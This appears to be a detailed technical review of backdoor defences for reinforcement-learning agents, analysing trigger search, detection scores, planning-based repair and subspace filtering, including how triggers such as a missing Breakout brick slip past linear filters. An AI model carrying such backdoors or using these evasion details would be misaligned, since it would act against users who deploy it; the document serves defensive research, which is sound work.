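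Tree search found no bad runs in benign agents, even though it searches for them much more intensively than random moves do. This favours the backdoor as the explanation for the bad runs. Running the random search on benign ants as well would settle the question.

The episode budget also affects the success rate. In Chen and colleagues' reproduction, PolicyCleanse found triggers on 60.9% of Humanoid seeds within 1,000 episodes, but they cite 80% from the original experiments, which allowed 3,000. If every seed had the same chance of success in each episode, tripling the budget should have raised 60.9% to about 94%. The smaller rise suggests that some seeds are much harder than others, so the success rate at one budget describes the search poorly. Plan2Cleanse still did better on Humanoid, with 99.7% after 1,000 episodes.

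The same number of episodes can involve different numbers of steps. With the original settings, 1,000 PolicyCleanse episodes in Humanoid take 60,000 steps, while 1,000 tree-search episodes take 10,000 if each ends at its maximum depth of 10 moves. For ants, the totals would be 90,000 for PolicyCleanse and 60,000 for tree search. On those assumptions, PolicyCleanse had more interaction than tree search under the episode limit in both cases.

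### From one seed to a verdict on the agent

A TDSR of 0.121 is a rate per seed, so it doesn't mean that the defence misses 88% of backdoors. A defender needs to find a trigger on only one seed to conclude that the agent has a backdoor. Guo and colleagues use this rule in one of their experiments, where they count an agent as backdoored if any of 60 seeds yields a trigger. In another, one seed was enough to identify about 80% of the backdoored agents in three of the four games, and three seeds were enough to identify all of them.

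If a search succeeds on each seed with probability $p$, and the seeds are independent, the chance of at least one success on $K$ seeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K .$$

The next table applies the formula to the network agents with minimal response.

| Search | TDSR | Chance of a find in 60 seeds | Seeds needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.015 | 60% | 305 |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.121 | Over 99.9% | 36 |
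| Plan2Cleanse | 0.735 | Over 99.9% | 4 |

The 61-point gap in TDSR between the two defences almost disappears at 60 seeds. Plan2Cleanse's main advantage is that it needs about a ninth as many seeds as the other defence, and each seed may take up to 1,000 episodes.

The formula overestimates the chance of detection when agents' rates differ. An agent with a rate of 0.01 has only a 45% chance of being caught in 60 seeds, and an average can hide such agents. Suppose half the agents have a rate of 0.24 and half a rate of 0.002. Their mean is 0.121, the same as PolicyCleanse's, but 60 seeds would catch nearly all of the first half and only 11% of the second, or about 56% overall. PolicyCleanse's standard deviation on these agents, 0.133, is larger than its mean. If that figure describes differences between agents, such a split is quite possible. Publishing the rate for each of the 10 agents would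 show whether the search is slow on all of them or fails on a few.

Running more seeds also makes false alarms more likely. If a search wrongly finds a trigger on one seed in 1,000, a benign agent has a 6% chance of being flagged after 60 seeds and a 39% chance after 500. Guo and colleagues tested 50 benign agents per game and found no triggers, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6% of agents. Chen and colleagues don't say how many benign agents they tested.

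### How many steps does a trigger take?

Chen and colleagues also compare the average number of environment steps needed to find a valid trigger. In Humanoid, Plan2Cleanse needs 46 steps and PolicyCleanse needs 765. In Ant, they need 384 and 1,296, respectively.

These averages are hard to reconcile with the success rates. With the original settings, 765 steps is fewer than 13 iterations of PolicyCleanse. If a typical search finished that early, the success rate would level off long before 1,000 episodes, yet it apparently climbs from 60.9% to 80% between 1,000 and 3,000. The averages may cover only the successful seeds, or they may divide all steps by all triggers found. In the second case, a search that finds one trigger and then many slight variations of it would have a very low average. A defender who only wants to know whether an agent has a backdoor needs the number of steps to the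 first trigger.

Failed seeds make a big difference. Let $a$ be the average number of steps on a successful seed and $B$ the number on a failed one, which runs until its budget is gone. The average cost per successful seed is then

$$a + \frac{1-p}{p}\,B .$$

The table below applies this formula with the episode lengths given earlier, assuming that the published averages exclude failures. The last row instead adds the 500 random sequences that the acceptance rule for ants requires, which take 30,000 steps at 60 moves each.

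| Steps counted | Humanoid, Plan2Cleanse | Humanoid, PolicyCleanse | Ant, Plan2Cleanse | Ant, PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 46 | 765 | 384 | 1,296 |
| With failed seeds | 76 | About 39,000 | About 3,800 | About 63,000 |
| As published, with one set of reference runs | 46 | 765 | 30,384 | 31,296 |

If the published averages omit failed seeds, they understate the advantage of Plan2Cleanse's tree search. Counting those seeds would increase it from a factor of 17 to about 500 in Humanoid, and from about 3 to 16 in Ant.

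In Ant, the reference runs have the opposite effect and nearly erase the difference. How much they matter depends on how often the defender reuses them. Spread over 500 seeds, they add only 60 steps to each. But at a TDSR of 0.946, a defender needs just two seeds for a 99% chance of catching a backdoored ant, so the reference runs could easily account for the largest share of the steps. Humanoid doesn't need them, because a defender can see that a robot has fallen without comparing it with 500 others.

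Step counts also don't include the computing time spent training the prober. Guo and colleagues report that 1,000 iterations took 138 minutes for ants and 154 for humanoids on an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, and that unlearning took nearly another two hours per agent. Chen and colleagues give no running time for their tree search.

### Does planning remove the backdoor or add skill?

In the phone network, a benign controller delivers an average of 12.1 gigabytes per second while the attacker's phone sends trigger signals. Plan2Cleanse keeps a backdoored controller above 11.5, even when the trigger rarely works. PolicyCleanse recovers less, and the gap widens as the trigger becomes less reliable. PolicyCleanse had only 1,000 state-action pairs for fine-tuning. If each pair took one new simulator step, collecting them used as many steps as replanning 20 decisions at 50 steps each.

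The races between robots gave a mixed result. With the trigger present, the humanoid agents won the following shares of their races:

| Humanoid agent | Races won |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 34.7% |
| Backdoored, PolicyCleanse | 39.7% |
| Benign, no defence | 47.0% |
| Backdoored, Plan2Cleanse | 53.3% |

In Ant, the winning rate was 40.3% with PolicyCleanse and 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to subtler trigger behaviour in ants. The planner may have missed the trigger or picked poor replacement moves, and it's impossible to know which from the winning rate alone.

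PolicyCleanse may have had too little data to perform at its best. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 state-action pairs for each kind of robot. The original experiments used 10,000 ordinary episodes for ants and 100,000 for humanoids, which would be 1 million and 10 million pairs at 100 steps per episode. But Plan2Cleanse uses about 2,000 simulator steps for each replanned move, so it reaches 50,000 steps after 25 replanned moves.

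In the humanoid experiment, the backdoored agent with a planner beat the benign agent. Removing the backdoor completely should bring the agent back to the benign level, a gain of 12.3 percentage points, but adding the planner produced a gain of 18.6. Chen and colleagues say that replanning also stabilises the control of a complicated body, which would make the agent a better racer.

This is plausible because the planner can compare 500 short futures at each alarm, which the benign agent can't do. The planner needs a model of the opponent to simulate those futures. If the model is close to the real opponent, the planner can roughly predict the opponent's next actions, while a fine-tuned agent has to react to what it observes.

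The 6.3-point lead over the benign agent could be partly or wholly due to chance. Chen and colleagues don't state the number of races, but all six winning rates fit a whole number of wins out of 300. With 300 races per agent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for the planner's 13.6-point lead over PolicyCleanse.

The missing control is a benign agent with the same planner, facing the same opponents and replanning in response to the same moves. If it also won about 53% of its races, the planner would have removed the backdoor's effect on winning, and the defended agent's lead over the ordinary benign agent would come from extra skill. If it won 60%, the backdoor would still be lowering the defended agent's win rate by nearly 7 points, even though the defended agent wins more often than a benign agent without a planner.

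## Locating a trigger, reconstructing it, or flagging the agent: why detection scores differ

The Atari planner can check for the trigger only after a search finds where on the screen it appears. The search by Chen and colleagues returns only a region, while other defences recover the trigger's pixels or classify the whole agent as backdoored or clean. Each type of output has its own kind of score.

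### Forty-nine cells and a vote

The search uses the idea that if a patch makes the agent move the wrong way, hiding the patch should bring back the right move, while hiding any other part of the screen should change nothing.

1. It takes a frame from a game and tests which of the 49 cells change the agent's action when painted over. The cells form a 7×7 grid and measure 12×12 pixels each.
2. If exactly one cell changed the action, that cell gets a vote. If none did, or several did, the search discards the frame.
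3. After a set number of frames, it returns the cell with the most votes. It also averages that cell's pixels over the frames that voted for it, which gives a rough picture of the patch.

Many triggered frames produce no vote. The agent may have been about to make the same move anyway, so hiding the patch doesn't change its action. In other frames, hiding the ball may change the action as well as hiding the patch, so there are two cells that affect the action instead of one.

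A 4×4 patch fits inside a single grid cell at only about 60% of its possible screen positions. At the others it crosses a cell boundary, so painting over one cell leaves part of the patch visible.

The search only works on data that contains the trigger, because painting over cells can remove a trigger but can't create one. A defender who screens games recorded before the attacker appears will find nothing, however bad the backdoor is. BIRD doesn't have this limitation, since it looks for triggers in a clean environment.

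To test the search, the team screened 1,000 frames for each of four backdoored agents, with a 4×4 trigger on a tenth of them. They also screened a benign agent with the trigger added to its frames. The table lists the votes beside the Pong scores for the same four patterns. The paper doesn't name the game the votes came from.

| Trigger | Votes for top cell / valid votes | Share of valid votes | Share of all frames | Pong, triggered, no defence | Pong, triggered, planner |
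|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 14/15 | 93% | 1.4% | 0.033 | 0.950 |
| Equals sign | 44/62 | 71% | 4.4% | −0.127 | 0.973 |
| Cross | 35/50 | 70% | 3.5% | −0.147 | 0.787 |
| Checkerboard | 60/64 | 94% | 6.0% | 0.053 | 0.880 |
| Benign agent | 9/18 | 50% | 0.9% | – | – |

The search picked the right cell for all four backdoored agents. The planner did best against the equals sign, which had one of the lowest vote ratios, and worse against the checkerboard, which had the highest. This makes sense if the planner receives only the winning cell, because a cell that wins with 71% of the votes is then as useful as one that wins with 94%.

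The search can also have a high vote ratio and still miss most triggers. About 100 of the 1,000 frames showed the square, and only 14 produced a vote for the right cell. That is enough to locate the patch, but the same test would be a poor alarm during play because it would miss about six in seven triggered frames. The planner still scored 0.950 against the square, so either its live check is more sensitive or correcting a few moves is enough to win most points.

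### Fourteen out of fifteen, or fourteen out of a thousand

Chen and colleagues report that the benign agent's top cell received 9 of 18 valid votes, which they note is not a majority. They then divide the same 9 votes by all 1,000 frames, get 0.9%, and conclude that the agent shows no consistent trigger.

The backdoored agents' results appear only as shares of valid votes, while the benign agent's 0.9% is a share of all frames. The roughly hundredfold gap between that figure and the 93% for the square therefore comes mostly from the change of denominator. The square and the benign agent score 93% and 50% as shares of valid votes, and 1.4% and 0.9% as shares of all frames.

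Both samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 70% to 99% for 14 out of 15, and 29% to 71% for 9 out of 18. If the true ratios were equal, a gap this large would occur about once in 100 tries, but the difference between 14 and 9 votes in 1,000 frames could easily be chance. These intervals are too narrow, because neighbouring frames look alike, so their votes are not independent.

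The decision rule matters more than the interval. The rule in the paper's appendix accepts a trigger if at least one frame is valid and a single cell has the most votes. The benign agent's top cell received 9 votes, so the agent meets this rule unless another cell tied with it. The team instead clears the agent because that cell has no more than half of the valid votes and less than 1% of all frames. One more vote for the cell would have made both conditions false.

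They also describe the 0.9% as the ratio for the trigger region, which suggests the benign agent's top cell was the one with the patch. If so, the patch sometimes changes a benign agent's move too, and a vote for the right cell is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems. A defender could set the threshold by first screening a few dozen other benign agents with and without the patch.

Rarer triggers would make the search much harder. At 50 policy queries per frame, each correct vote for the square took about 3,600 queries. If the trigger appeared on 0.1% of frames instead of 10%, the defender would need about 100,000 frames, or 5 million queries, to collect the same 14 votes. The square agent had one stray vote in 1,000 frames, so 100,000 frames might produce about 100. The correct cell would still get the most votes if the stray votes were spread evenly over the screen, but not if most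 of them fell where the ball usually is.

### A perfect localiser with an F1 of 0.20

Chen and colleagues warn that their search identifies only a region, while the methods they compare it with reconstruct the trigger's pattern, "making a direct comparison on detection accuracy less meaningful". That description fits BIRD and Neural Cleanse, but the third method, Provable Defense, filters frames and does not determine whether an agent has a backdoor.

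The usual score for a reconstruction is F1, which combines two measures. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of SHINE on patch triggers, precision is the share of the recovered trigger that overlaps the true one, and recall is the share of the true trigger that the defence recovers. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

SHINE scores 0.998 in Pong, so its recovered patch is almost exactly right.

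Scored the same way, the Plan2Cleanse search would get an F1 of at most 0.20 against a 4×4 patch. The search returns the correct grid cell, which has 144 pixels, but the trigger fills only 16 of them. Recall is 1 because the cell contains the whole trigger, while precision is 16/144, or 0.11. Yet for the square trigger, the vote ratio is 0.93 and the defended agent scores 0.95 in Pong.

The ceiling is 0.12 for the 3×3 patch used to test SHINE. Neural Cleanse scored 0.268 against the patch, more than twice that ceiling, but the agent retrained on Neural Cleanse's result still lost more points than it won.

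A finer grid would raise the maximum F1. With cells of 4×4 pixels, a well-aligned trigger would fill its cell and F1 could reach 1. But the grid would have 441 cells, so each frame would take 442 queries instead of 50, and more triggers would cross a cell boundary. The extra queries would be wasted if the planner only needs the trigger's approximate location.

F1 doesn't reliably predict the retrained agent's return, even when every method tries to reconstruct the patch. Yuan and colleagues compared SHINE with three methods built for image classifiers: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and STRIP. The next table shows each method's F1 and the retrained agent's score in an environment with triggers. "Direct retraining" means ordinary training in that environment without a recovered trigger.

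| Method | Pong F1 | Pong score | Breakout F1 | Breakout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | −0.010 | – | 16.40 |
| Direct retraining | – | 0.032 | – | 20.37 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.268 | −0.102 | 0.296 | 11.50 |
| STRIP | 0.853 | 0.624 | 0.909 | 22.32 |
| FeatureRE | 0.936 | 0.124 | 0.962 | 15.36 |
| SHINE | 0.998 | 0.728 | 0.997 | 28.63 |

FeatureRE reconstructs the trigger better than STRIP in both games, but its agents score much lower than STRIP's. In Breakout, FeatureRE's agent scores lower than one with no defence, despite an F1 of 0.962. FeatureRE and SHINE use the same retraining procedure, yet in Pong they differ by 0.06 in F1 and by 0.60 in score.

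SHINE's own results vary in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues tested it on twelve Pong triggers, covering three shapes in four sizes. F1 was 0.998 for both the 3×3 and the 4×4 square, but the retrained agents scored 0.728 and 0.548. The best score, 0.818, came with a lower F1 of 0.976. Across all the triggers, the correlation between F1 and the score is −0.29, but with so few points and every F1 above 0.95, this is not evidence of a link either way.

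F1 seems to track the score when the trigger stays the same. When Yuan and colleagues cut the number of recorded games from 1,000 to 200, F1 fell from 0.998 to 0.978 and the Pong score fell from 0.728 to 0.698. So F1 may help a developer tune one defence, even though it can't rank different ones.

A deeper problem with scoring against the planted patch is that it may not be the only trigger. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* raises this problem for image classifiers, where researchers plant backdoors to test whether explanation methods highlight the right pixels. Backdoors tend to generalise, so other patterns can also set them off. A defence that finds one of these patterns has found a real weakness, but its F1 may be close to zero.

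### Sorting ten agents

BIRD also tests whether the agent as a whole is backdoored. It adds the recovered trigger to every step of a game and measures how much reward the agent loses. If the loss is at least 90% of the largest reward difference in that environment, BIRD flags the agent as backdoored. Chen, Guo and colleagues, who developed BIRD, tested this on five backdoored and five benign agents in each of nine settings.

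They report F1 here too, but now it counts agents instead of pixels. Precision is the share of flagged agents that have a backdoor, and recall is the share of backdoored agents that BIRD flags. If it flags $f$ agents and $t$ of them are backdoored, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{f+5} .$$

A detector that flags all ten agents gets an F1 score of $10/15$, or 0.667, without examining any of them. BIRD also scored 0.667 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a contest in which one simulated humanoid tries to get past another. It may not have flagged all ten, because catching four backdoored agents with three false alarms, or three with one false alarm, gives the same score. F1 doesn't distinguish these outcomes, although they would mean very different things to a user.

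The 90% threshold may partly explain the low score. In that game, even the true trigger reduces the agent's win rate only from 52.8% to 16.5%, a fall of about two-thirds. But BIRD's test uses reward, which need not fall in proportion to wins.

BIRD did much better in other settings, with an F1 of 0.909 in the Atari game Qbert and 1.0 against one of the multi-agent attacks. But a perfect score on ten agents is weak evidence, because a detector that raises no false alarms on five benign agents could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

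The Space Invaders results suggest that BIRD's false alarms vary between tests. Its F1 was 1.0 with the default trigger, 0.909 with a circular one and 0.833 with a 5×5 one. If each score comes from a single sorting of ten agents, they correspond to zero, one and two false alarms. The five benign agents were the same each time and BIRD judges each agent separately, so the most likely explanation is that its search involves random sampling, which lets a benign agent pass one test and fail the next.

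Another possibility is that the scores are averages over several runs, because some of the paper's F1 values can't come from sorting the agents once. BIRD compares its reward test with an older test, which flags an agent if its recovered trigger is small. It reports the older test's best F1 after careful tuning as 0.571 in Qbert, 0.347 in the multi-agent setting and 0.263 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. No split of ten agents into flagged and unflagged gives 0.347 or 0.263. None of the three values can be the best possible result either, because a threshold high enough to flag every agent would score 0.667.

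F1 also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches every backdoored agent and wrongly flags one benign agent in five. On the ten-agent test, its F1 is 0.909. If only one downloaded agent in 100 were backdoored, about 95% of its alarms would be false and its F1 would be 0.09. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate, reported separately, would be the same in both cases.

In You-Shall-Not-Pass, BIRD's repair worked much better than its detection. With the trigger present, fine-tuning raised the backdoored agents' win rate from 16.5% to 46.7%, recovering 83% of the loss the trigger had caused. These averages cover all five backdoored agents, whether or not BIRD had flagged them, so a user who repaired only flagged agents might do worse. If BIRD missed two of the five, and each agent matched the average, the group would win about 35% of its games.

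### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If repair can succeed where detection fails, a defender might skip detection. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a partial shift in that direction within TrojAI, a US government research programme. The programme began by trying to determine whether whole models had backdoors and later put more emphasis on mitigation.

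*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical basis for removing backdoors without detecting them. Earlier work by Goldwasser and others had shown that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect without breaking standard cryptography. The 2024 paper compares removal to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

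The simplest example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses $P$ to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it to add the two results. The $u$ cancels out, so the sum is right if all three answers are correct. This happens about 61% of the time, even if $P$ is wrong about $x + y$ itself. Repeating this with 101 different values of $u$ and taking the most common answer gives the right sum about 99% of the time, without identifying which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

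Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for machine learning models, but only where the correct answers are close to certain kinds of function, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The answer at one point can then be worked out from the answers at other, random-looking points, which the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted. Nobody knows how to do this for a Breakout agent, because the right move on one screen can't be worked out from the right moves on a set of random screens.

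Adding random noise to the screen and taking a majority vote is not a substitute. The paper notes that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers at every point near the target, so all the noisy copies can give the same wrong answer.

The opposite approach is to recover the trigger completely. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. A defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun that procedure to get a model that recognises triggers as well as the backdoored one. The attacker therefore can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

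Kaneko claims this result only for reconstruction, not for detecting a backdoor, eliciting a single trigger or removing the behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because a defender with thousands of labelled triggers already knows there is a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that write the backdoor directly into the weights.

Among the defences for agents, SHINE comes closest to a routine precaution. It looks for a trigger, but Yuan and colleagues recommend it for any agent, without first deciding whether the agent has a backdoor. A planner could also skip that decision by searching at every step, but this would take 330,000 simulator steps per full Breakout episode and could end the planner's perfect record in games without the trigger.

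Detecting backdoors is still useful. A buyer who learns that an agent has one can reject it, warn other users and stop dealing with the supplier. A repaired agent that plays well gives the buyer no reason to do any of this. Detection before deployment can also prevent the first attack, whereas SHINE and the Plan2Cleanse screening need data in which the trigger has already appeared.

A planner also needs detection to decide when to search. Suppose the trigger is on a share $p$ of an episode's $T$ steps, and the planner's check opens the search on a share $q$ of triggered steps and a share $a$ of the others. The expected number of searches is

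$$T\,[\,pq + (1-p)\,a\,] .$$

The estimate of 66,000 simulator steps for a full Breakout episode under attack assumed a perfect check. With a check that misses half of the triggers, the planner would use only 33,000 steps. Because worse detection can lower the step count, the count is hard to interpret without $q$ and $a$.

These two rates describe detection within a game, which is a different task from judging whether the agent has a backdoor. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) presents a classifier that detects triggers during a game from activity inside the agent's network. A planner could use such a classifier to decide when to search, but it would need access to the network's internals, which Plan2Cleanse does not require.

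### Scores that every defence can report

Vote ratios, pixel F1, agent F1 and the trigger detection success rate (TDSR) for opponents' movements measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Defences that change what the agent does can be compared by the agent's return with and without the trigger, whether they recover a whole patch, one cell or nothing.

False alarms on benign agents can also be compared if researchers all test the same agents and report counts. Showing at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% requires 59 benign agents with no false alarms. For a defence that doesn't classify agents as benign or backdoored, researchers can instead report how it changes a benign agent's return. Yuan and colleagues found that, without triggers, SHINE's retraining changed a benign agent's score from 0.778 to 0.769 in Pong and from 27.50 to 26.27 in Breakout.

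We can't tell from the return alone whether a weak result comes from poor detection or a poor response. Chen and colleagues argue that good mitigation shows that detection worked, because the planner can act correctly only if it has useful information about the trigger. But a planner can also improve an agent's ordinary play, as it may have done in the humanoid races, so some of the gain could come from running it at almost any time. Running the planner equally often but at random steps would measure that part of the gain.

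A second control is to give the planner's check the trigger's true location and appearance, which the evaluators know because they planted the patch. The check then starts a search on every triggered frame and on no others, so any remaining loss comes from the planner.

The cross trigger in Pong would be a good test case. The planner scored 0.787 against it, while the same agent scored 0.940 without the trigger. If giving the planner the trigger's true location raised the score to 0.93, nearly all of the loss would be due to missed triggers or false alarms, and a better check would fix it. If the score stayed near 0.79, the planner would need longer rollouts or more of them. For a fine-tuning defence, the equivalent control is to retrain the agent on the true trigger instead of the recovered one.

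## Provable Defense: clean samples in theory and practice, and scores that change between papers

In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed the test-time filter from the Atari comparison for users who can't retrain an agent but can run it somewhere safe for a while. Their example is a driver who downloads a driving policy and tests it for a few days in an enclosed facility.

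It is unclear how much clean data Provable Defense needs. In theory, it needs trillions of samples for an Atari game, but the experiments used tens of thousands at most.

### Filtering every frame

An observation of four stacked Atari frames, each 84×84 pixels, is a list of 28,224 numbers, or a point in a space of 28,224 dimensions. Clean observations don't fill that space, because many pixels change together and some never change at all. The defender finds the directions in which clean observations do vary and discards everything else:

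1. The defender runs the agent for $n$ episodes in a clean environment and keeps one state from each, $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
2. They compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j s_j^\top$, which records how the pixels vary together. (The formula assumes that the average state is zero.) The eigenvectors of this matrix, $\hat u_1, \hat u_2, \dots$, are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the clean states vary along each one.
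3. They keep the first $d$ directions, which span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace.
4. During deployment, they replace each observation $s$ with its projection, $\sum_{i=1}^{d} \hat u_i \hat u_i^\top s$, and pass the result to the agent.

Bharti and colleagues first tried this on the game Boxing, where their agent observed 32 bytes of the emulator's memory instead of the screen. One byte is always zero in ordinary play, and the attacker's trigger sets it to 255. Because that byte never varies in clean states, the projection resets it to zero and the agent never receives the trigger. The team tested up to 24 clean samples, which were enough to restore normal play.

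The defence assumes that every trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. If so, projecting a triggered observation gives the same result as projecting the clean one. Within that limit, the attacker may choose a different trigger at every step, based on everything that has happened so far. The proof also assumes that a small change in the observation changes the agent's action probabilities only slightly, and that triggered observations aren't too large on average.

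If $d$, the number of directions kept, is too small, the filter erases parts of the game that the agent needs, and if it is too large, the filter lets the trigger through. In Breakout, Provable Defense kept about 20,000 of the 28,224 directions.

### A bound in the trillions

In its short form, the number of clean samples that guarantees near-optimal play is of order

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2} .$$

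$D$ is the number of dimensions of an observation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The defender chooses $\varepsilon$, the loss in value that they will accept from estimating the safe subspace with a limited sample. Value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so value can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

For a stacked Atari frame with $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible value is 100. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore means accepting a loss of 1% of that maximum, and the formula gives

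$$\frac{28{,}224}{(0.01)^4 \times 1^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{12} ,$$

or 2.8 trillion samples. The largest Breakout experiment in the paper used 36,864, about 77 million times fewer. Even $\varepsilon = 100$, which would allow the agent to lose everything, gives 282 million.

These figures ignore all constants. The full theorem requires

$$n \ge \frac{C\,d\,B^2 L^2 K^4 \lVert\Sigma\rVert^2}{\delta_*^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right) .$$

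Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is a constant the paper doesn't specify. $B$ limits the average size of triggered observations, $L$ limits how sharply the agent's action probabilities respond to a change in the observation, and $K$ describes how widely clean states spread. $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the variance of clean states along their most variable direction. The eigengap, $\delta_*$, is the difference in variance between the last direction kept and the first one discarded.

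Multiplying 2.8 trillion by the factor $d$ alone, which is 20,000, gives about $5.6 \times 10^{16}$. The ratio $\lVert\Sigma\rVert/\delta_*$ is at least 1, and it could be enormous because the team kept every direction with a variance of at least $10^{-10}$. A defender can't confidently estimate the other constants. $B$, for instance, depends on what the attacker does.

The theorem also includes an error that more samples can't reduce:

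$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean states along the $i$-th direction, so the sum covers everything the filter discards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, the discarded variance must total less than $10^{-8}$ to keep this error below 1. That is a reason to keep directions in which clean frames barely vary, although each one gives the attacker more room for a trigger.

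30,000 samples may still be enough. Under its assumptions, the bound gives a number of samples that is guaranteed to work against any allowed trigger. A much smaller number may work for a particular game, but a defender has to find it by experiment. The bound is useful because it shows that a finite number suffices and how that number grows. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 4, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by 10,000.

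### What one clean sample costs

The original procedure takes each sample from a separate episode, because neighbouring frames are too alike to count as independent. So 32,768 samples require 32,768 clean episodes. If each lasted 500 steps, that would be about 16 million environment steps. Bharti and colleagues found that roughly twice as many correlated samples worked equally well. Collecting 65,536 consecutive frames would take only 65,536 steps, 250 times fewer.

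The comparison with planning depends on how many clean steps Provable Defense is given. In their Plan2Cleanse experiments, Chen and colleagues gave it 12,000, which put the break-even point in Breakout at 20 replanned decisions. With 65,536 steps, the break-even point would be 109 decisions, about one full episode under attack, and with 16 million it would be about 27,000.

A budget of 12,000 steps also limits the filter, because 12,000 states can span at most 12,000 directions, and Provable Defense kept 20,000. That paper reports that keeping too few hurts performance, yet the filtered agent in Plan2Cleanse scored almost as well as the original agent did without triggers. The likely reason is that those games were capped at 550 steps. Short games have fewer arrangements of missing bricks, so fewer directions may be enough to describe them.

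### A brick that should be there

The white square that Bharti and colleagues used as a trigger in Breakout looks nothing like the rest of the game. Vyas and colleagues, who proposed detecting triggers from activity inside the agent's network, tried a missing brick instead. It blends in because bricks disappear throughout normal play, but the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible.

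With 32,768 clean samples, the filter removed a white square, and the agent scored higher than in the clean game. The filter brought no improvement against the missing brick. Varying the number of directions up to 28,000 made little difference.

In clean games, each brick is present in some frames and gone in others, so the filter has to keep the direction that represents its absence. The trigger is unusual only because one brick is gone while its neighbours remain, and a linear projection can't remove a combination of directions it keeps. More clean data wouldn't help, because bricks would disappear in those frames too.

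Vyas and colleagues also report that the filter took several days to run, longer than training the agent. It ran faster in Yu and colleagues' timing test, where preparation took 56 minutes and 1,000 episodes took 77 minutes, but the same episodes took under 14 minutes without a defence. Much of the extra time must come from the size of the projection, which takes about 800 million multiplications per observation when applied as a single matrix.

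### Eight clean episodes, or eight clean states

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, applied the same kind of filter to agents that control mobile phone networks. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, at 20 successive time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. The filter keeps 20 directions in this 160-dimensional space. The short formula gives 16 billion samples for this case at $\varepsilon = 1$. The team normally used 2,048 clean states, but they report that the filter still recovered 100% of the lost return with only eight.

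It isn't clear whether the eight clean samples were episodes or single states. The paper sometimes calls them "clean episodes", but the experiment varies their number from 8 to 2,048, and elsewhere the paper uses 2,048 as a count of states. If each calibration episode lasted 50 steps, as the test episodes did, eight episodes would supply 400 states. Eight single states can't span 20 directions, and the paper reports stable results only with about ten or more.

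The test may also be too easy to show how much clean data a filter needs. The agent has only two actions, maintaining service and degrading it, and the first is always right. A filter that replaced every observation with the clean average would probably also score 100%, because the agent would pick the same good action every time. In Breakout, such a filter would stop the agent from following the ball.

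In the main experiment, Uddin and colleagues confined each trigger to the directions that the filter discards, which guaranteed the defence's central assumption. They then let the attacker disturb the measurements freely. The share in the next table is the length of the part of the trigger outside the safe subspace, divided by the trigger's total length. The rows are four published methods of planting a backdoor.

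| Attack | Share of trigger outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Recovery falls steeply as more of the trigger moves into the safe subspace. This agrees with the missing-brick result, though four points are too few to establish the shape of the curve. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations, recovered 95% to 100% in all four cases. The failure therefore comes from the linear projection rather than from filtering in general.

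The data used to estimate the subspace must also be uncontaminated. Estimating it from data with 10% contamination cut recovery against the unrestricted BadRL trigger from 99.9% to zero, because the filter then treated the trigger as normal. The same contamination did no harm against triggers confined to the discarded directions.

### The same defence in Breakout, five times over

Bharti and colleagues ran Breakout games until they ended naturally and found that, with enough clean samples, the filter restored the agent's normal score. They published the scores only as a graph, with 20 games behind each point, which is few for Breakout. If the scores had the same standard deviation as those of Yu and colleagues' undefended agent (125), the standard error would be 28 score points.

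Four later papers also report Breakout scores for Provable Defense. Chen, Guo and colleagues compared it with BIRD, Yuan and colleagues compared it with SHINE, and Chen and colleagues compared it with their planner. The fourth set of scores comes from Yu and colleagues, who proposed the BehaviorGuard monitor.

| Paper | No defence, clean | No defence, triggered | Provable Defense, clean | Provable Defense, triggered | Steps with trigger | Longest episode |
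|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
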